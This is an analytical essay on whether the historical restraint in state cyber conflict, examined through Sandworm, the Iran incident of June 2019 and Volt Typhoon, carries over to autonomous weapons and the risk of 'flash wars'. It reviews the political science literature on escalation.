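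The first finding is less certain than it sounds. In the DCID, the number of incidents at severity level four more than doubled between versions 1.5 and 2.0, to 115, while the total grew by only 63 percent, which fits the ratchet. But degradation's share of operations fell from almost 15 percent in the data up to 2016 to less than 11 percent in the data up to 2020. The team also rebuilt the dataset in between, so both changes may come partly from the coding. EuRepoC's average intensity was 3.3 in August and September 2026, above the all-time average of 2.7, but for targets in the European Union it fell from 2.8 in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026), an article in Computers & Security, seems right to complain that researchers often use such counts and scores as a stand-in for escalation without clear rules.

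The individual cases are better evidence of growing intensity. Before Stuxnet, the public knew of no state that had wrecked machinery through a computer network. Since then, hackers have caused blackouts, tampered with a safety system and cut off service at a national phone company. According to Rottinger and colleagues, 69 percent of the Russian operations against the European Union in 2025 included disruption, up from 55 percent the year before. Attackers have become bolder about what they target, but the worst outcomes have not become steadily worse, as they would if intensity worked like a ratchet. Nothing since 2010 is known to have destroyed as much machinery as Stuxnet, and no attack since 2017 has cost as much as NotPetya.

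The second finding is stronger. The main known exception in Healey and Jervis's account is Israel's 2019 air strike on a building that housed Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty. The cases after 2020 do not overturn the finding. In Ukraine and Iran, the cyber attacks accompanied wars that governments had decided on for other reasons, and the attack on Poland led to no fighting.

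This finding covers only the attacks that have happened. Their victims lost money, data or some hours of electricity, and no government has had to decide how to respond to a cyber attack that killed hundreds of its citizens. Albania came unusually close to treating a cyber attack as an armed one. In 2022 Iranian hackers struck its government systems because the country was hosting an Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

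## The case that restraint is built in and carries over to weapons

Albania responded to a damaging cyber attack by expelling some diplomats. Many political scientists would expect roughly this kind of response. They think cyber attacks have stayed limited because hacking is a poor way to fight or start a war. If they are right, step 3 of the argument holds and the quiet years have a structural cause. Fewer people openly defend step 4, which extends the same restraint to autonomous weapons. The case for it has to draw on several authors, most of whom were writing about something slightly different.

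This view of cyber attacks is fairly new. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, said that officials and academics had long assumed that cyber operations were dangerously escalatory. That consensus began to shift only recently, mainly because of war games, statistics and surveys. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, quoted Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who wrote that cyber attacks "aren't unusually escalatory. If anything, the opposite is true." An article in War on the Rocks lists influences that amplify or dampen cyber conflict and accepts that the dampening ones explain why hacking "has not yet escalated into conventional war".

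### What an attacker gains

Thomas Rid follows the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz in defining an act of war as one that is violent, is meant to force an enemy to do something, and has a political purpose. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article and later a book, he examined the known cyber attacks and found none with all three features. He concluded that states use computers for sabotage, espionage and subversion, which they have practised against each other for centuries without always going to war.

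Rid's claim that hacking can replace violence is more useful than his definition, which cannot restrain anyone. Hackers could kill passengers by derailing a train, even if he called the attack sabotage. But if hacking replaces violence, some cyber attacks are acts of restraint. Stuxnet showed that a state can wreck a rival's centrifuges without bombing them, and a state can also steal documents without sending a burglar.

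In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), Erik Gartzke questioned what an attacker would gain from a cyber Pearl Harbor. He argued that damage matters between states only if it changes what they can do to each other afterwards, or if the threat of more damage wins a concession, and that cyber damage rarely does either. The victim restores the power, rebuilds the computers and still has its army. Threats are also hard to make, because an attacker who proves that it can shut down a grid shows the victim which vulnerability to fix.

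Gartzke used the Pearl Harbor comparison to argue against cyber Pearl Harbor warnings. Japan attacked the American fleet to gain time, which its forces used to seize territory in South-East Asia and the Pacific. A purely electronic attack would enrage the victim in the same way, but without an army to take advantage of it, the attacker would gain almost nothing. The states best able to exploit such an attack have strong conventional forces, and they have other ways to get what they want. This fits events in Ukraine and Iran, where hackers supported armies and air forces that were already attacking.

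This reasoning applies only to attackers who want to gain something. A government that expects to fall anyway, or a group that only wants to kill people, would not have this reason for restraint.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains why hacking so often disappoints the people who order it. A hacker has no force of their own inside the target. They have to make the victim's machines misbehave, and to stay hidden until the machines do. Maschmeyer compares this to a spy who takes a job in a factory in order to sabotage it. It is cheaper than an army and harder to trace, but the secrecy takes constant work. That work limits three things:

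- Speed, measured by the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity, which combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control, both over the systems the hackers have entered and over what happens as a result.

The trilemma is that a gain in one of these tends to cause losses in the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and can do less with their access. Hackers who break into more systems are more likely to be noticed, and a victim who notices can delete the malicious program and close the hole. Hackers who want to avoid unintended damage need more time and usually have to settle for fewer targets. Maschmeyer thinks an operation can maximise at most two of the three. To do well on all three, hackers would need exceptional skill and exceptional luck.

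The 2015 blackout in Ukraine illustrates the trade-off. On 12 May 2014, Sandworm emailed staff at the electricity companies from a hijacked server at a Portuguese university. Although the attachments were about Ukraine's railways, somebody opened one. The hackers needed about five months to get from the office computers to the control systems, and another fourteen to learn how to operate the equipment. After these 19 months of preparation, they caused an outage that lasted six hours, affected less than 1 percent of the population and amounted to about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily electricity consumption. The operation could easily have failed, because all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, though none had acted on it.

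Sandworm's next attempts showed the same trade-off. The 2016 attack near Kyiv took 31 months and was meant to do lasting damage, but the hackers did not notice that the target's equipment reversed network addresses, so some of their commands were nonsense. NotPetya took them only six months and spread to an enormous number of computers, but then they could not stop it. By Maschmeyer's account, it reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about half a percent. Its scale was largely accidental, yet it was the only one of the five operations he studied that measurably shifted the balance of power.

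Four months after NotPetya, Sandworm released BadRabbit, which used largely the same code. This time the hackers made the encryption reversible, and the program spread only when victims clicked on a fake software update. BadRabbit took twelve months to prepare and hit about 200 targets, most of them in Russia. Sandworm had added control but lost speed and almost all of the intensity. This pair of attacks is the best evidence for the trilemma, because the hackers, the code and the type of damage were nearly the same in both.

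Five operations by one country are a small sample. Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because hacking should have been unusually easy for Russia there. The languages are similar, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of the industrial equipment was Russian, so the failures are stronger evidence than they would be in a harder setting. However, the theory is rather hard to contradict, because an operation that falls short on any of the three counts supports it, and only one that does well on all three would be evidence against it.

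Some analysts think Russia was mostly practising in Ukraine. If so, the poor results are weaker evidence of what it could do in earnest. Maschmeyer replies that an attacker who uses a tool risks losing it, because future victims can then protect themselves. He also quotes Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, who called the idea of mounting a whole attack merely as a test "extraordinarily weird".

In 2021 Maschmeyer wrote that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and gone back to spying, but the next year it attacked the country's power grid again. The general finding has held up better. In *Goodbye Cyberwar*, Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty judged that cyber operations in Ukraine had been "either too slow, too weak, or too volatile" to matter much strategically.

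The theory's most important consequence for escalation is that hacking is least useful in an acute crisis, when governments are most tempted to do something drastic. Replying to Healey's (2022) criticism of the theory, Maschmeyer (2022) wrote that cyber operations become less attractive the more important and urgent the goal is, and a government in an acute crisis has an urgent goal. He makes an exception for nuclear powers that expect to fight each other eventually, such as the United States and China. He thinks cyber operations are more likely than usual to be worthwhile between them, because ordinary force is too dangerous.

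### Spies and poor escalators

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who studies intelligence, described cyber conflict in 2019 as mainly an intelligence contest. Rivals try to learn more than each other and use what they learn. They undermine each other's institutions and alliances, sabotage equipment, and set up access to use later. Governments have long experience with such contests. They expect others to spy on them, and when they catch a spy they protest, arrest or expel people, and carry on. Albania responded in this traditional way in 2022.

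This habit should calm most disputes, since most recorded operations are espionage. It works less well for pre-positioning, because the victim can't easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Another contributor to the Atlantic Council discussion pointed out that the only difference between reconnaissance and an attack is often what the operator intends.

Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan looked directly at escalation in "Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation" (2019). Their thesis, in the Saltzman Institute's summary, is that escalation has not occurred because cyber operations are poor tools for it. They gave four reasons, which are easiest to see from the side of a government that has just suffered a cyber attack and wants to hit back harder:

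1. It may have nothing ready. If nobody broke into a suitable target months ago, there is no target to hit this week.
2. If it does have access, it cannot be sure what an attack will do, and the effect may well be small.
3. An attack uses up the access. Intelligence officers who have been reading the other side's messages through the same hole will object.
4. It could send bombers instead, but the damage it has suffered is seldom bad enough to justify that.

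The first two points overlap with the trilemma. The third adds a restraint from inside the government, where spies and soldiers want different things from the same network. The fourth depends on cyber attacks staying mild, so it cannot explain why they are mild.

*Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, which Lonergan wrote with Shawn Lonergan, adds that secrecy eases the pressure on both sides. If the public never hears of an attack, the victim can take weeks to investigate or pretend that nothing happened without looking weak. The book makes a narrow exception for nuclear forces. They depend on computer networks and are entangled with conventional forces, so an intrusion could cause an escalation that the hackers never intended.

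### The cyber firebreak

Even a mild weapon can start a war if the victim is angry enough. Surveys suggest that people are less angry about cyber attacks than about other attacks with the same results. Researchers call this difference a firebreak, a recognised line between kinds of force that escalation is less likely to cross.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the Naval War College, tested this on almost 1,100 American citizens recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each respondent read about an imaginary attack on critical American infrastructure. In some versions the enemy used hackers, and in others it used aircraft or nuclear weapons. The researchers also varied the consequences, such as casualties and financial cost, so they could compare attacks that did the same harm by different means. They described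 the early results for Good Authority.

| Means of an attack that kills thousands of Americans | Respondents willing to retaliate with air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 42 percent |
| Conventional attack | 55 percent |
| Nuclear attack | 62 percent |

If people cared only about consequences, the three figures should be about the same. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is therefore evidence of a firebreak. But the firebreak is fairly weak, because two in five respondents were still willing to bomb a country over a cyber attack.

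Kreps and Schneider were unsure why the gap exists. Perhaps people could not imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands, since none had. Perhaps they doubted that anybody could identify the attacker, or found an attack without bombs less frightening. If people lack imagination, the first deadly attack could close the gap quickly, but doubts about the attacker's identity would last longer. *Responding to Uncertainty* also calls the reason unclear and notes that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism provoke similar psychological responses.

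Other surveys have also found that people prefer restraint when the harm is limited. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) described an experiment in which 800 respondents, also from Mechanical Turk, chose a response in a cyber crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent wanted minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted to escalate more sharply. In the accompanying war game, participants playing Beijing's leadership tended to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy.

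The firebreak weakens as the harm grows. Leal and Musgrave (2023) ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to separate their effects. Americans supported retaliation in kind, but became willing to go further as deaths and economic damage mounted. A cyber Pearl Harbor would cause both kinds of harm, so the firebreak would probably be weakest in the case where it matters most.

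All of these respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The evidence on officials is more limited, although Kreps and Schneider mention crisis war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to respond with military force.

### June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved air strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes before the strikes, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

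US Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers at about the same time. According to press reports, the targets included systems that controlled missile launches and a database that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, used to plan attacks on oil tankers. An Iranian minister said American cyber attacks had not succeeded. Iran did not respond to the Cyber Command attack with force.

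Almost every mechanism in this literature seems to have played a part. Officials told reporters that the operation had been in preparation for weeks, so the access was ready when the president needed it. The attack killed nobody. It was also quiet enough for Iran to deny that it had worked, which spared Iran's leaders from having to retaliate. Healey and Jervis call the general pattern "pressure release", in which a government that feels it must act can do so without killing anyone.

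But nobody knows what Trump would have done without the cyber attack, so nobody can show that it calmed the crisis. Trump said he stopped the strikes because of the expected deaths, not because he had a better option. The military had prepared the cyber operation in advance, and it might have gone ahead alongside the bombing.

The wider claim has the same weakness. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (Atlantic Council, 2019) drew on simulations and surveys. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the American government, objected that such claims are "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because nobody had designed the research to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* adds that there is no experience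 of such operations in a crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the United States.

The calm did not last. Within seven months the United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. The events of June 2019 show that a leader can use a cyber attack as a substitute for bombing, or at least as a consolation for not bombing. The president also had enough time then to ask how many people the bombing would kill.

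### From networks to weapons

Nobody has data on flash wars, so any evidence about them has to come from related cases. The guest on the Texas National Security Review's podcast episode *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) described a respectable way to handle a similar problem. There was little data on cyber attacks on nuclear forces but plenty on cyber operations in general, so the guest's article applied the general findings to the nuclear case. The guest also called it "kind of irresponsible" to rely on analogies such as Pearl Harbor, Armageddon or 9/11. Unlike those analogies, a finding about how hacking works can be checked against the new case piece by piece.

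The case for restraint with autonomous weapons also needs a reason for governments to hold back before a crisis, when they decide what to deploy and how much to delegate. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, offers one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that many frightening scenarios require armed forces to act against their own obvious interests. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. Leaders also dislike giving up options, and a president who lets a machine decide when to fire can no longer choose to wait.

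Some evidence suggests that this caution is real. Horowitz says the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such weapons. The US Air Force planned a crew for its new B-21 bomber, at least for nuclear missions. "I like the man in the loop," said Robin Rand, the general in charge of its nuclear forces in 2016. Horowitz adds that AI might even slow a crisis down, because if software recognised a missile launch sooner, a leader would have more time to work out whether the warning was false.

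Horowitz argues that a state's caution depends heavily on how confident it is in its second strike, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a riskier system because it is faster. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted, and treats Russia, which has spoken of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as a large exception. Autocrats have a further motive to automate because they often distrust their own soldiers, who, unlike an algorithm, could join a coup.

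Armed forces can also believe that a system works when it doesn't. Horowitz expects this mostly in the early years of a technology, when enthusiasm exceeds performance. His examples include the American Patriot missile batteries that shot at friendly aircraft in 2003, after their operators trusted the software meant to tell friend from foe too much. He also cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its advice when better evidence contradicted it. A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard if the human behaves like this.

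Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a different reason to doubt that war will soon run at machine speed. AI needs good data and people who agree on what they want from it. Companies have both because they work within laws, technical standards and fairly stable markets, but war destroys these conditions. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that favour machine learning, from a list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, including clear goals, large data sets and a situation that does not change quickly. Only one, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war than in business. Lindsay adds that if AI speeds up war, the situation will change faster, which makes it harder for AI to perform well.

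His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised on its software and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, for which the navy sometimes flew programmers out to its ships. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

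Lindsay concludes that armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible and that people and machines will mostly work in teams. He jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". He comes closer than the others to arguing from the cyber precedent when he compares tales of robot wars to the "myths of 'cyber war'" that brought so much money into cyber security.

One of the eight conditions, that the task needs no long chains of reasoning, is dated because AI handles those far better than it did in 2023. The point about data holds up better, since a war between two armies that have never fought each other still supplies few examples to learn from. But this shortage of data does not clearly favour restraint. Parnas's warning about software that first encounters an enemy in battle is very close to the fear of a flash war. Commanders will keep people in charge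 if they understand the problem, but if they deploy the weapons anyway, Lindsay's argument implies that the weapons will make mistakes, and he acknowledges that many weapons already have fully automated modes.

Erica Lonergan's view of AI carries weight here because she helped build the case for restraint in cyberspace. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) recommends that researchers build on what they know about deterrence in cyberspace. AI and cyber technologies both have many civilian and military uses, and both involve secrecy and deception. Governments have mostly failed to deter malicious hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific situations, and she tentatively suggests that the same may be true of military AI.

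She also warns that autonomous weapons could weaken the reassurance that deterrence needs alongside a threat. The other side must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. An autonomous weapon may make the threat more believable, but it weakens the reassurance if nobody can call it back, or if the adversary suspects that nobody can. Speed has the same double effect, since a very fast punishment may arrive before anyone can halt it. She ends by calling for research into what might trigger AI-enabled escalation, so she treats step 4 as an open question.

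### Which restraints carry over

Some restraints on cyber attacks are specific to how hacking works, while others come from the incentives of leaders, who would face similar choices with any weapon.

| Restraint | Source | Does it hold for autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy lets a victim wait or look away | Medium | Mostly no. An explosion is hard to hide, though the owner of a drone may be unclear |
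| Access takes months to build and is easy to lose | Medium | No. A weapon in range needs no way into the enemy's network |
| Victims can often repair the damage | Medium | No, once people are dead or a ship has sunk |
| An attack uses up a source of intelligence | Medium | Rarely |
| People react less strongly to hacking than to bombing | Medium | No. A missile from an autonomous weapon is a physical attack |
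| Damage alone wins little | Both | Partly. Weapons can destroy the forces that would hit back |
| Leaders fear the war that would follow | Incentives | Yes, when people decide whether to attack |
| Leaders want to keep their options open | Incentives | Yes, when they decide how much to delegate |
| Armed forces want equipment that works | Incentives | Yes, unless they overrate it or fear being too slow |

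Only the restraints that come from incentives clearly carry over to weapons. This seriously weakens step 4, because the medium explains much of the cyber record. The trilemma, the firebreak and three of Borghard and Lonergan's four reasons all depend on the medium. Their fourth reason, that bombing is out of proportion to the harm, depends on it indirectly, since the difficulty of hacking keeps the harm small. In Kreps and Schneider's survey, a majority wanted air strikes in response to conventional attacks, and an attack by autonomous aircraft would presumably count as one.

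Weapons without crews may also encourage restraint. Iran destroyed an expensive uncrewed aircraft in June 2019, and Trump gave the absence of deaths as a reason for holding back. Leaders might show the same restraint if two drones shot at each other, but the drones' lack of crews would not help much if they shot at a ship with 300 sailors on board.

The cyber record also suggests that an incentive to keep control of a weapon does not guarantee control. Sandworm's officers presumably wanted a tool that worked and that they could control, as Horowitz would expect, but Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that they released NotPetya without realising how far it would spread. They were more careful with BadRabbit, but only after NotPetya had done damage around the world. If a military learned caution with autonomous weapons in the same way, it would avoid serious harm only if its first accident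 were small.

Horowitz's argument is also strongest for nuclear weapons, which he mainly writes about. An accidental nuclear launch could destroy the country that made the mistake, so its leaders have strong reasons to insist on control. Those reasons are weaker for a cheap drone or a ship's defensive gun, because a single error might kill a few people, while reacting too slowly might mean losing the ship. A flash war would probably start with weapons like these.

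## The case that the calm is temporary

Most known cyber attacks took place either in peacetime, between governments that wanted to avoid a war, or during a war that had already begun. Very few took place in the dangerous period when a government expects a war but has not yet started one. Jason Healey, who has worked on cyber policy at the White House, and the late Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on nuclear strategy, thought the lack of such cases was a good reason not to rely on the record of calm. They thought the restraint was real but depended on circumstances. If they were right, step 3 of the argument for discounting flash war warnings fails.

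Healey and Jervis argued that cyber operations calm disputes in quiet times but can inflame them in acute crises, an idea they called situational stability. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether hacking is escalatory in general. They used "stability" as engineers do, to describe a system in which a push in one direction sets off forces that push it back. Of the four mechanisms they described, Pressure Release pushes a dispute back towards calm, while Spark, Pull Out the Big Guns and the Escalation Inversion push it further away.

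### Four mechanisms

In June 2019 the United States called off air strikes on Iran but went ahead with a cyber attack, an example of Pressure Release. Iran seems to have used cyber operations in the same way. In September 2020 the New York Times reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States and was allowing only cyber activity. Healey and Jervis expected Pressure Release to keep working as long as both sides strongly want to limit their conflict.

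"Spark" is a crisis that begins in cyberspace. Rival governments keep breaking into each other's networks, and each treats the other's intrusions as a reason for more of its own. The American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, and dozens of other countries set up cyber commands too. With so many people testing each other's limits, somebody may eventually go too far. Secrecy makes this more likely. Healey and Jervis guessed that only a few dozen American officials know everything their country and a particular rival are doing to each other, so everybody else may mistake a reprisal for an unprovoked attack.

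Their best example starts with the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records in 2016. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin was convinced that the United States was behind the leak, and this was one of his reasons for interfering in that year's presidential election. American hackers later disrupted the main Russian troll farm. These events formed a chain of provocation and response, but it stopped well short of war.

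Pull Out the Big Guns applies when two countries are close to war over something unrelated to computers, such as an island or a border, and their leaders turn to capabilities they had held back. Much of Borghard and Lonergan's case for restraint is weaker in such a crisis. A government that fears defeat worries less about whether a cyber attack will work perfectly or whether it will lose a source of intelligence. Its opponent is also frightened and more willing to respond with bombs.

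The Escalation Inversion is the most worrying of the four, because it turns the calming features of hacking into dangerous ones. Access to an enemy's network is perishable, so a government that expects a war anyway has a reason to use it before the enemy finds it. The torpedoes that Japan secretly adapted for shallow harbours in 1941 were likewise most useful before the Americans knew about them. James Miller, once the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". Such an attack may kill nobody and may be reversible, which makes it look low-risk. Healey and Jervis even found the firebreak in Kreps and Schneider's survey alarming, because if Americans take cyber attacks less seriously than bombing, an adversary may think it can get away with a cyber attack.

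This argument holds even if cyber attacks are less powerful than people fear, as long as leaders believe the fears. Healey and Jervis cited the long life of the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" as evidence that many do. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the old warnings as hype, because exaggerated warnings could make leaders more inclined to strike first.

### The same hack at two moments

Suppose a country's hackers can shut down the computers that control a rival's missile batteries. In a fairly quiet year, the rival shoots down one of the country's drones. The country's president wants to respond without killing anyone and orders the hack. The batteries go offline, no bombing follows, and the rival's leaders tell the public that nothing happened.

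Now suppose both countries have called up their reserves, their fleets are within range of each other, and each expects the other to attack. The president orders the same hack, again hoping to avoid bloodshed. The rival's commanders see their batteries go offline and cannot tell whether this is a warning or the first minute of an air raid. They still have some working missiles but may soon lose them. The code is the same as before, but this time the victim has good reason to expect something worse within minutes.

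In 2001 and 2002 Gary McKinnon, a British man looking for evidence of UFOs, broke into American military systems and kept about 2,000 computers offline for days. He compromised air defences and the Atlantic Fleet's logistics, and Pentagon officials wondered which enemy was responsible. The intrusion ended as a criminal case, but Szarejko and Arquilla (2021) argued in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* that the consequences could have been dire if it had happened during a major international crisis.

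Healey and Jervis also recalled the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when an American destroyer dropped training depth charges on a Soviet submarine. The submarine's captain reportedly thought a war might have started and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. They noted that the American navy was following a procedure it had approved in calmer times. They expected military hackers, some working through loosely controlled proxies, to have even more freedom than those naval commanders.

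### Doubters and worriers

Healey returned to the question in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025), written with Virpratap Vikram Singh of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. They called the two camps "doubters" and "worriers". Doubters think states will not risk war even over serious cyber attacks, based mainly on the history of cyber conflict and the limits of hacking as a tool. Worriers expect cyber operations to cause or worsen crises, and give more weight to how cyberspace is built and how much more hostile the world may become.

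Healey and Singh borrowed a framework from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems stable. In it, dampeners reduce the effect of a disturbance and amplifiers increase it. Their dampeners are mostly the restraints that Borghard, Lonergan and others had already described. The amplifiers include the new cyber commands, which need to justify their budgets; the lack of direct channels between rivals; and software flaws that millions of computers share, which can let one attack spread much further than the attackers intended.

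Feedback lag, the time between an event and the system's noticeable response to it, is one of two quantities that would help show which side is winning. If the Iranian attacks on American banks that began in late 2011 were revenge for Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, the lag was more than a year. The victims may have forgotten Stuxnet by then, or may never have seen it as a provocation.

Feedback gain is the size of a response relative to what caused it. At a gain of one half, each attack draws a reply half as severe, and the exchange soon dies out. At a gain of 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times as severe as the original attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the gain of cyber conflict. Healey and Singh thought that longer lags and larger gains make war more likely. They are probably right about gain, but a longer lag can make war either more or less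 likely. A slow response may look like a new attack, but waiting also gives the victim time to find out what happened.

Healey and Jervis read the history as showing strong feedback within cyberspace, where attacks have grown more intense, and weak feedback between cyberspace and ordinary war. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Valeriano and Jensen's finding that only about a third of operations drew a cyber response, usually at the same level or lower. If most attacks go unanswered, better technology might explain the growth just as well as provocation does. Healey and Jervis had answered a similar objection by noting that officials keep citing their rivals' behaviour as the reason for their own expansion, and that Iran built up its hacking forces after Stuxnet. These examples show that some feedback exists, but not how strong it is.

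Healey and Singh expect the dampeners to weaken if international institutions decline, and the amplifiers to grow if crises become more frequent and intense. They say nobody can yet assess the balance between the two with confidence.

### Decades of peace between the major powers

The worriers' main objection is that the cyber record covers only the decades after 1991, when the major cyber powers seldom settled their differences by fighting each other. Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder suggested in a draft paper that the restraint might "merely be an inherited characteristic from the global balance of power", meaning that governments may have avoided war over cyber attacks because they were avoiding war in general.

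Some events outside cyberspace support this. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter, but that doesn't show that aircraft collisions are inherently calming. A peaceful period can make many kinds of provocation look safe, and the cyber record alone is not enough to separate the effect of hacking from the effect of the period.

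The scope condition threatens some explanations for the calm much more than others. Leaders' fear of a wider war could disappear once they think the war is coming anyway, but hacking would still be difficult. Sandworm failed to do lasting damage near Kyiv in 2016 because it had misunderstood the equipment, not because it was holding back. Anyone who thinks the calm is temporary therefore also has to explain how an attacker could overcome Maschmeyer's trilemma in a crisis, when there is no time to prepare. The most plausible answer is that the attacker prepared years earlier.

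### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has spent years inside American infrastructure networks. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021 and describes it as ongoing. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made it public in May 2023. The group's targets included communications, energy, water and transport on the American mainland and on Guam, a western Pacific island with large American bases. Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

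American agencies went further in February 2024, saying they had found signs that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so the group was active well before 2021. According to SecurityWeek, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, thought the hackers' targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. The agencies believed the hackers had entered office networks to reach the systems that run machinery. The Record reported that they had also taken information about relays and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. Such information is far more useful for turning off the power than for finding out what a government is thinking.

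The hackers were hard to find because they mostly used tools already on their victims' computers, a technique called living off the land. In a statement published by the American transport security agency (TSA, 2024), CISA and its partners inferred that China was preparing destructive attacks for use "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". They said such attacks would endanger Americans' physical safety and slow the military, and they described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage to pre-positioning. Nobody has published a Chinese order or plan that would confirm this inference about China's intentions.

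The United States has tried to break up the networks behind such campaigns. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hacked devices that Volt Typhoon used. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a years-long China-backed operation that used hacked internet-connected devices against key sectors and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

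Volt Typhoon had meanwhile replaced the KV Botnet. In October 2026 researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described a system they call Silent Train (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*). Since late 2023 Volt Typhoon has hidden the origin of its traffic by routing it through short-lived chains of hacked office routers and other equipment. It can build a new chain in less than two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, railways, water and energy organisations and emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were affected too. Michael Horka, the lead researcher at Black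 Lotus Labs, told Kapko that Silent Train is very hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

### Restraint or preparation

China has had this access for years and is not known to have damaged anything with it. People who doubt the warnings can reasonably call that restraint, because states prepare for many wars they never fight, and an intruder who stays quiet for five years is not looking for an excuse to attack. People who believe the warnings can reply that the hackers are waiting for the situation they are preparing for.

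The calm can be evidence of both restraint and preparation. A nuclear missile that has sat in its silo for forty years is evidence of both, and nobody infers that it would stay there in a nuclear war. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) noted that researchers face a related problem because the most successful deterrent threats "leave no evidence behind". If China has held back because it fears American retaliation, the calm shows that deterrence works in present conditions, though it may not work in others.

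China probably wouldn't put so much effort into hiding its hackers and replacing whatever the Americans take down if it thought cyber attacks on infrastructure were useless. It could be wrong about their usefulness, or be collecting options because they take few resources. But two of the doubters' arguments look weaker here. Gartzke said that an electronic Pearl Harbor is pointless without an army to take advantage of it, and in a war over Taiwan, China would have one. According to Maschmeyer's trilemma, effective operations are slow, but pre-positioning gets the slow part done before the crisis starts.

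Breaking into networks in advance probably completes only part of the preparation for a cyberattack. Sandworm was inside the control systems of Ukrainian power companies for more than a year before it could cause the 2015 blackout. The public evidence on Volt Typhoon mostly concerns office networks and stolen documents, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its victims it could shut down.

Even when a database records pre-positioning, its categories can make the activity look much like spying. EuRepoC, for example, classes Volt Typhoon as data theft and as hijacking with misuse.

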